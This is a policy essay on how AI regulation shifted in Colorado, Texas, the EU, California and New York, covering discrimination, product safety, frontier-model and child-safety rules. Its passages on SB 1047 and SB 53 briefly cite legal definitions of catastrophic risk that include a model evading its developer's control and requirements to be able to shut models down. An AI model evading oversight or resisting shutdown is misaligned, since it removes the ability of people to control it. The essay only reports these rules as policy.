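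Federal case law partly supports both sides. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims about jobs since 1971 and confirmed in 2015 that they apply to housing, while warning against racial quotas. But in 2009 it ruled for white firefighters in New Haven after the city threw out a promotion exam on which Black candidates had done badly. It held that the city could not discard the results for fear of a disparate impact suit unless it had strong evidence that it would lose. The court did not decide whether disparate impact law conflicts with equal protection.

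The Justice Department's case is therefore stronger on what a nervous company might do than on what Colorado's Act required. The New Haven ruling shows that employers do sometimes overcorrect, but the Act required reasonable care rather than equal results. Colorado never made these arguments to the court. Weiser, the defendant as attorney general, did not oppose the federal intervention and agreed the same day to suspend enforcement, so no judge has heard a full defence of the Act.

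### Texas and Virginia

Two other states had rejected Colorado's approach a year earlier. Virginia's Democratic legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025 that required reasonable care and impact assessments for high-risk AI. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March. He argued that it would especially burden small firms and start-ups, and that existing laws already covered discrimination and misuse of data.

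In Texas, the Republican legislator Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a bill much like Colorado's, then replaced it with a far narrower one after strong opposition from business. Governor Greg Abbott signed the new version in June 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

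That difference would probably be decisive for the warehouse applicant. The Texas AI law keeps the language of discrimination but covers only intentional discrimination. Nobody at the company meant to exclude older people, so the law would not help her, however lopsided the scores were. She would have to rely on earlier employment law.

### Cost, federal pressure and the frame

The dates suggest that cost mattered more than the charge of "woke AI" in ending Colorado's duty of care. Polis objected in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, citing innovation and competition. The working group published its rewrite before xAI sued. Virginia and Texas dropped similar rules in 2025 without any federal lawsuit. Colorado also removed the duties that would have cost companies money every year.

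Federal pressure probably still had an effect, since legislators had failed to agree several times without it. Trump's order, which threatened broadband money, was three months old when the working group published its proposal. The lawsuit made it riskier for Colorado to keep the old Act, though legislators already had to act before the June start date. The sequence of events cannot show how much each cause contributed, because business lobbying, the approaching deadline and the federal case all pushed legislators toward replacing the Act.

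Polis faced that pressure, but in 2025 he had also supported the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed.

The discrimination frame influenced the outcome because it led to a remedy that was expensive to carry out. A disparity between groups shows up only when someone collects data and compares results, so a law against it tends to require every company to measure regularly, including companies that have harmed nobody, which costs much more than giving notice. As xAI pointed out, the legislature had also made no formal findings of discrimination by AI in Colorado, so opponents could argue that the law's costs were definite and its benefits uncertain. Facial recognition campaigners, by contrast, could cite Robert Williams's case and published error rates.

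Rules on unequal effects can survive. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act so that, since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against workers or applicants in protected groups. That rule extends an existing civil rights law and does not require a risk programme or a yearly assessment. It may have lasted because it costs less to follow, though the differences between the two states' governors and legislatures may also have mattered.

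Colorado's legislature was still willing to regulate AI to address other harms. In the session when it removed the duty to prevent discrimination, it also passed a Chatbot Safety Act with protections for teenagers.

### A new law that nobody can enforce yet

xAI's lawsuit, which continues although the law it attacked is gone, has also put the replacement on hold. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the parties' request to stop the attorney general from enforcing either the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in that session. The order lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case proceeds. It protects every company, not only xAI, and violations during that period will stay exempt from enforcement afterwards.

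xAI does not have to request the injunction until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August, with details of what counts as influencing a decision and what a human reviewer must do, according to Byte Back (2026). The office scheduled a hearing for 26 October and must adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. If it finishes at the end of December, xAI will have until late January to file, and a ruling will take longer. The warehouse applicant could have a right to an explanation on New Year's Day and no official able to enforce it.

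By mid-November no judge had ruled on any of xAI's claims. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) lists only one docket entry since April, a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI may have little left to challenge, because the new Act omits the duty of care and the diversity exemption, and covers developers only when their software is meant for these decisions. EPIC expects that some or all of the claims may now be moot.

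A federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the repealed law in July, two months after Polis signed the replacement, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. If the new Act comes into force, only the attorney general will be able to enforce it. Legislators gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee's time.

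## The EU AI Act: product safety and fundamental rights

In May 2024, days after Colorado's legislature passed its first AI law, EU governments gave final approval to a much larger one. Both laws singled out "high-risk" software, such as programs that rank job applicants. Colorado's law focused on discrimination, while the EU's was based on the product safety rules that keep dangerous toys and lifts off the market. Campaigners spent three years trying to add protections for fundamental rights to the EU law.

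The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows common rules so that goods can cross borders freely. Its first recital (a numbered paragraph giving the law's reasons) lists the functioning of the internal market before health, safety and fundamental rights. Member states may not restrict AI further unless the Act allows it. The US Senate rejected this kind of limit, called pre-emption, by 99 votes to 1, but the EU had common rules to replace national ones.

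### From lifts to hiring software

Under EU product-safety law, legislators write broad requirements and leave the technical detail to private standards bodies. Authorities presume that a product complies with the law if it meets an approved standard. The manufacturer checks the product, sometimes with an outside inspector, attaches the CE mark and can then sell it in every member state. National market surveillance authorities can test goods already on sale and order a recall.

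The Act applies this system to AI, which it divides into four risk classes. It bans a short list of practices (Article 5), sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems and transparency requirements for some others, such as chatbots (Article 50), and leaves the rest alone. Some high-risk systems are parts of products that already need a safety check, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others are standalone systems used in one of eight areas, including employment, education and policing (Annex III).

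| Step | A lift | Software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The lifts law covers it | High-risk, because employment is on the list (Article 6, Annex III) |
| Requirements | The car must not fall | Risk management, checks of the data for bias, records, human oversight (Articles 9 to 15) |
| Standards | Engineers' standards for cables and brakes | Standards for the same duties, which are late (Article 40) |
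| Conformity check | An outside body takes part | The developer checks its own work (Article 43) |
| Market surveillance | Inspectors can order a repair or recall | Inspectors can order a correction or withdrawal (Article 79) |

Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the Act lists rights as "public interests" alongside health and safety, so a developer must address all three in the same risk management process. Engineers can agree on how much weight a lift cable must hold, but they have no comparable way to decide how many more older applicants than younger ones a program may reject.

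### What campaigners added

The Commission's draft of April 2021 put duties on companies but gave almost no rights to the people their software assessed. It contained four bans, but no right to complain or get an explanation. Consumer and digital rights groups lobbied the European Parliament, which added most of the provisions described below in its position of June 2023.

The list of banned practices grew to eight. The additions include software that predicts crime from a person's profile alone, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted copying of face images from the internet, the method Clearview AI used to build its database.

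Article 27 requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. Parliament wanted this from nearly every organisation that uses such a system. The final version covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that countries may demand more than Article 27 does, whereas developers' duties are the same everywhere because they are meant to let AI products circulate.

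Under Article 85, anyone who thinks someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the person a decision. Parliament also proposed a right to take an inactive authority to court, but negotiators dropped it.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that relied on a high-risk system and significantly affected them. The consumer federation BEUC takes credit for this right in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Scholars at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, observed that the article was adopted with little discussion and doubted that it would add much to the similar right in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

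If the 58-year-old who lost out on a job at a Denver warehouse had applied in Hamburg instead, the Act, once fully in effect, would help her in some ways that Colorado's new law does not. The developer would have to check its data for age bias before selling the software. The warehouse company would have to tell her that it used the software and, if she asked, explain the software's part in her rejection. But the company would not have to assess the effect on her rights, because it is a private employer that does not provide a public service.

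### One clause through four drafts

The most bitter argument over the list of bans was about police use of live facial recognition, which the Act calls "real-time remote biometric identification". The Reclaim Your Face campaign, which European Digital Rights (EDRi) coordinated from late 2020, called it "biometric mass surveillance" and wanted a ban with no exceptions. The campaign framed the harm as one to privacy, worrying that people might stay away from a protest or a clinic if they knew cameras could identify them.

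| Text | Whom the ban covers | When police may still scan live |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Police | To find victims and missing children, stop an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in a long list of crimes with maximum sentences of three years or more |
| Council (national governments), December 2022 | Police | As above, plus threats to critical infrastructure and other crimes with maximum sentences of five years or more |
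| Parliament, June 2023 | Everyone | Never |
| Final Article 5(1)(h), 2024 | Police | To find missing people and victims of certain crimes, stop an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or find suspects in 16 kinds of crime with maximum sentences of four years or more |

Parliament adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, after rejecting the centre-right group's attempt to restore the police exceptions. Its press release called the practices it wanted to ban "intrusive and discriminatory", combining the privacy and discrimination frames. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* describes how Parliament gave up the full ban six months later, after three days of talks with national governments. The final article keeps the Commission's phrase for when police may use the cameras, "strictly necessary".

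The campaign won some restrictions. The list of crimes is shorter than in 2021, and police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system before using it. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Countries must pass their own law to use the exceptions, and they can choose a complete ban instead. British police can put someone wanted for shoplifting on a live watchlist, which no EU country could allow.

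Every exception to the ban concerns the person police are looking for, but Reclaim Your Face objected to scanning everybody else. The British judges discounted that same intrusion in Edward Bridges's case. The ban does not apply to shops or stadiums, though the GDPR limits what they can do with biometric data.

The effect of the "mass surveillance" argument is hard to judge. The campaign's petition collected about 80,000 signatures, far short of the million that would have obliged the Commission to respond. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for a ban in June 2021, and their view may have influenced legislators more. The privacy frame did affect the Act's legal basis. The rules on police biometrics rest on Article 16 of the treaty, which protects personal data, because the article on the internal market was a poor fit.

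### Can a product check protect a right?

Academics disagreed from the start about whether this kind of law could protect rights. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which know little about fundamental rights and are influenced much more by companies than by campaigners. They also criticised the draft for giving affected people no way to complain, a problem that Article 85 of the final Act partly fixed.

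Nathalie Smuha and colleagues, in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), objected to how much the draft Act left to developers' judgment. When a government limits a right, a court asks whether the limit is necessary and proportionate, and some limits are never acceptable. A developer managing risk under Article 9 instead estimates how likely and serious a harm is, reduces it, and decides whether what remains is acceptable. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit made a related argument in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025), that tools designed for physical dangers work poorly for rights, whose meaning depends on the situation. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) concludes that the Act pays "limited attention" to rights because it is primarily a product-safety law.

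*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues instead that the two approaches are compatible if the assessment begins with the system's purpose. An assessor would weigh possible harm to people's rights against any legitimate interest the system serves, much as a court would, and the judgment would not have to rest on the risk calculation alone.

That is a sensible way to read the Act, but it relies on developers to act as judges of their own products. The critics also have a stronger case on some harms than on others. Discrimination is at least partly measurable: NIST already publishes false match rates by group, and a standard could limit the gap, although choosing the limit would be a political decision that standards bodies are badly placed to make. Mass surveillance has no comparable measure, so legislators could address that complaint only by prohibiting the practice,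 which they did in Article 5, where no conformity check applies.

It is also unclear who would notice a breach of rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the role of market surveillance authorities in identifying such breaches as one of the Act's open questions. These authorities are often the same kind of office that inspects electrical goods.

### The Digital Omnibus

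The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends several others. The proposal became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before the deadline. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

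Legislators gave two main reasons for the postponement. The technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessors that the system needs. These delays made compliance a heavier burden than legislators had expected. The explanation is plausible, and it shows a practical drawback of the product-safety approach. Because the Act left the detail to standards bodies, their lateness became a reason to postpone the protection of rights as well.

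The delay affects the rights that campaigners won. Article 27 is in the postponed chapter, so no organisation has to assess the impact on fundamental rights until December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are postponed too, so people probably cannot rely on it yet. Developers also have a reason to release high-risk systems before the duties begin, because systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

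EDRi, Amnesty International and seven other organisations called the package a rollback in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They described a pattern that starts with framing safeguards as burdens and continues with "targeted" simplification, delay and exemptions. They blamed industry and the German government for a change that moves AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules. They argued that machinery law deals with injuries but does not cover bias or the monitoring of workers.

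The privacy and discrimination frames conflicted in one of the amendments. A company that wants to know whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Article 4a extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems and models. Legislators justified the extension as protection against discrimination, while EDRi warned that it would make the use of sensitive data routine.

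Another amendment lets an organisation reuse parts of its data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment. That saves paperwork, but EDRi says most data protection assessments concentrate on data security. If organisations copy them, their fundamental rights assessments could end up covering only privacy.

Europe's retreat was still smaller than Colorado's, because the EU kept its duty to look for discrimination and only moved the date.

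### A new ban in a law about delay

The same regulation added a ban to Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. People usually call the first kind "nudification" apps. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

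The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most member states saw no need to change the list of banned practices when the Commission consulted them in May 2025. The Commission's Omnibus proposal also left the list unchanged. Then, early in 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated thousands of nude images of real people, including children. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) presents the ban on nudifier apps as following the worldwide outrage over those images. Several governments and political groups in Parliament proposed the ban as an amendment to the Omnibus, which was already in the legislative process and due to pass before August.

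The scandal explains the timing well, but it does not fully explain why legislators were ready to ban one practice immediately while postponing duties that cover hiring, credit and policing. Part of the reason is that a ban can apply without a technical standard or an outside assessor. Campaigners could also point to a gap in the law. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supported the ban, arguing that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly deal with how such images spread, not with the tools that make them.

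The ban also burdens few companies. An app built to undress people has to leave the market, but a general image generator may stay if its developer has taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent such images, such as training it to refuse and filtering its output. A large developer that already does this loses little. But the high-risk duties would reach thousands of companies that have never been in a scandal, and those companies had lobbied for a delay.

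The two measures were also described very differently. Supporters of the ban could name the victims, the culprit and the remedy in one sentence. In the regulation's recitals, legislators called the images "sexual violence and abuse", particularly against women, and listed harm to safety, dignity and private life together. They described the postponed duties mostly in terms of standards, deadlines and compliance costs. That description omits the rejected job applicants whom the duties would protect, and who usually do not know that software ranked them.

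The wording of the ban on nudification tools combines several older approaches. Consent comes from privacy law. The test for general image generators comes from product safety, because it depends on whether misuse was reasonably foreseeable and whether the developer had adequate safeguards. Megan Garcia's lawyers made a similar argument about Character.AI's design. Some advocates for victims think the ban is too narrow. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports one objection, that the ban protects victims only if they are identifiable in the picture.

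The ban may also have made the delay easier to vote for. The Commission put both in the headline of its press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), and promised to "protect citizens" as well as help business. Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led the negotiations for Parliament's civil liberties committee, defended them together in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, saying that the deal gave companies legal certainty and that he was proud Parliament had fought for the ban. Members did not vote on the two separately at the end, so nobody can tell how many accepted the delay for the sake of the ban. Support fell anyway, from 569 votes for Parliament's negotiating position in March to 423 for the final text in June, when 174 members abstained.

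One official reason for postponing the high-risk duties was that countries had not set up their enforcement authorities. The ban depends on many of the same authorities, but legislators let it start before every country was ready to enforce it. In June, only eight member states had named their authorities. In late November, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

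## Safety arguments in law: frontier models and children

The safety frame covers both the harm chatbots may do to children and the catastrophes frontier models might cause. American parents who say a chatbot contributed to their child's death can name a victim, as EU legislators could when they banned nudification apps, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe. In autumn 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on each issue, two weeks apart. He had already vetoed a much stronger bill on catastrophe, and he vetoed a stronger bill on children the same day he signed the weaker one.

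### SB 1047: testing, shutdown and liability

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered models adapted from one of these at a cost of more than $10 million.

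The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

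Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. After that, it had to undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model covered, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

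Wiener gradually softened the bill. The June 2024 version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe and created a state division to accredit auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). By August, the standard was "reasonable care", as in Colorado's law of that year, and the division was gone. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* identifies another amendment, requested by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as the most significant. It says the amendment let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. But Anthropic (2024) pointed out in a letter to Newsom that the attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm. The bill's list of remedies supports this, because the harm condition applies to the fines.

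Anthropic's letter did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the state's main business lobbies, several Democrats in Congress and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. The Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the final one by 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by the senator's office.

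### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected mainly to the bill's threshold. Newsom (2024) argued that a rule covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others he had signed that month on "specific, known risks".

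OpenAI (2024) had drawn a similar line for a different reason, arguing that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and belonged to the federal government, while states could usefully write rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. This would have left the regulation of frontier models to Congress, which had passed no law on them. After the veto, Senator Wiener said that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", his office reported.

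The threshold is unlikely to have decided the matter. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, uses the same figure of 10^26 calculations and takes no more account of how people use a model. It differs from the earlier bill in what it requires of developers.

### SB 53: publish a plan and report incidents

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group led by three academics and policy researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and cited the tobacco industry's concealment of what it knew about cancer. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote SB 53 the next month to follow the report. The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is weak evidence of support for frontier rules, because it came before he added them.

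As enacted, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

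Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce these risks. With each new model they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not punish safety staff who report dangers to the authorities. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million for each breach, and only the attorney general can sue.

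The bill has no shutdown requirement, no audit and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. By September, Wiener had made several concessions to opponents. He had dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the top fine from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed the bill.

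In 2024, Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 warned that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also recommended a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 fines companies that break their own commitments, but a company can avoid those fines by committing to little. Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway, praising its disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before (Anthropic, 2025). Amodei similarly told KQED that SB 1047's "precise tests" would soon have become out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). That is a harsh description, since Anthropic had said in 2024 that the bill's safety protocols were flexible policies with details left to the companies.

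Anthropic's better argument for California's AI safety law is that it makes it harder for developers to backslide on safety. The largest developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but a company under competitive pressure might have stopped. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

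Enforcement depends on someone discovering a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that favours stricter rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An auditor would have had access to the unredacted protocol.

### New York's RAISE Act

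New York went through the same change in six months. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, with votes of 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. That version forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Violators faced fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with language close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

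| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | As in SB 53 |
| Developers covered | Over $100 million of computing power for one model | Full duties above $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
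| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed Hochul's version while asking for a federal law. Others in the industry opposed the bill's sponsors. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz, had already named Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress.

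Voter opposition does not explain why the shutdown requirement was dropped in Sacramento and Albany. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". People tend to agree with a statement when a pollster offers no alternative, so actual support is probably lower, but it is unlikely to be low enough to account for the requirement's removal.

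### Chatbots and children

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, had the support of Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies over her son's death. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, and leaves out customer service bots and similar tools. Since January 2026, companies that run them have had the following duties:

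- **Disclosure:** if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human being, the company must make clear that it is not one.
- **Crisis protocol:** the company must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to a crisis service.
- **Children:** if the company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them.
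- **Reports:** from July 2027, the company must tell the state's suicide prevention office each year how often it made crisis referrals.

Anybody injured by a breach of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 53 gives no such right, because a risk of catastrophe is spread over everybody, whereas a bereaved family can identify itself as the injured party. The right to sue also means that a parent who can show the company had no crisis protocol doesn't first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a defective product.

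Other states have copied this approach. New York has required a crisis protocol and regular reminders since November 2025. Washington, Oregon and Colorado passed chatbot laws in 2026, and Washington's requires hourly reminders for children. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

The child-safety argument is popular enough to protect a state law from federal pre-emption. The federal law that President Trump's order called for would pre-empt state rules on frontier models but spare those on child safety. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report that about 80 percent of Americans wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, had campaigned against pre-emption.

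The same survey suggests that voters distinguish between the two kinds of harm less sharply than politicians do. Respondents judged whether the company should face major fines for several described incidents. Seventy percent said yes if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if a rogue system shut down a power plant. Only 43 percent said yes for bad homework help. Extinction came last in message rankings, but people seem about as willing to punish a catastrophe as a death when they judge a described event.

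### The same limit for both arguments

On 13 October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill by Assemblywoman Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors.

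AB 1064 and SB 1047 both made release depend on the product being safe enough, and Newsom vetoed both. He signed SB 53 and SB 243, which let companies release any product if they disclosed certain information and had a written procedure. SB 243 was weakened before it passed. An earlier version would have banned rewards designed to keep users hooked, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support after late amendments.

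Neither sympathetic victims nor a hypothetical catastrophe got California a rule on release. The kind of harm affected details such as who can sue and whether a law needs a size threshold. How far the rule restrained companies seems to have depended more on what the industry and the governor would accept. But these were only two vetoes by one governor, and a governor in another state might have drawn the line elsewhere.

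### Does one agenda displace the other?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues, who had written a well-known paper together on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter distracted from harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such a distraction in public opinion, but this does not settle whether it occurs in legislatures and institutions.

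Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat who sat on the House science committee, complained in a letter that SB 1047 was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought the science of testing models was too young to support legal duties.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) wrote that the California legislature considers bills one at a time and does not expect any single bill to cover everything. More than 50 AI bills were introduced that session, and about 30 were still under consideration. He listed nine, including bills on election deepfakes and on impact assessments for automated decisions, and added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed these.

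Wiener also denied that the bill was about extinction, saying that it concerned engineered pathogens and attacks on the power grid. This was a change of emphasis from two months earlier, when the Assembly committee had recommended SB 1047 as a strong framework for oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The bill's definition of harm fits his description better, but its supporters' language had given Lofgren something to criticize.

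Later events don't support the idea of displacement. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophe, and signed several of the nine, including those on election deepfakes. He cited the bills he had signed to justify the veto, so if anything, the present harms displaced the future ones. AB 2930, the bill on Wiener's list closest to the discrimination frame, did die in the legislature that August. Its author was Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had supported SB 1047, and business groups fought it for much the same reasons they fought Colorado's law. Some competition between bills is likely because legislators have limited time, but a shared opponent explains the failure of AB 2930 at least as well.

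### What happened to the safety institutes

The critics have a stronger case when it comes to institutions. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said he was deeply concerned that the institute's scope no longer included bias.

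The American institute also changed its name in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In July the White House told NIST, the centre's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk.

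Britain and the United States dropped bias from their agendas but kept work on weapons and hacking. Catastrophe researchers probably did not cause this. The British change came days after the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety and both countries declined to sign the final declaration. Lutnick's language comes from the campaign against "woke AI" that the Justice Department later took to court in Colorado. Both governments also dropped the word "safety." Work on catastrophe continued under another name because it could be presented as national security, while work on discrimination could not.

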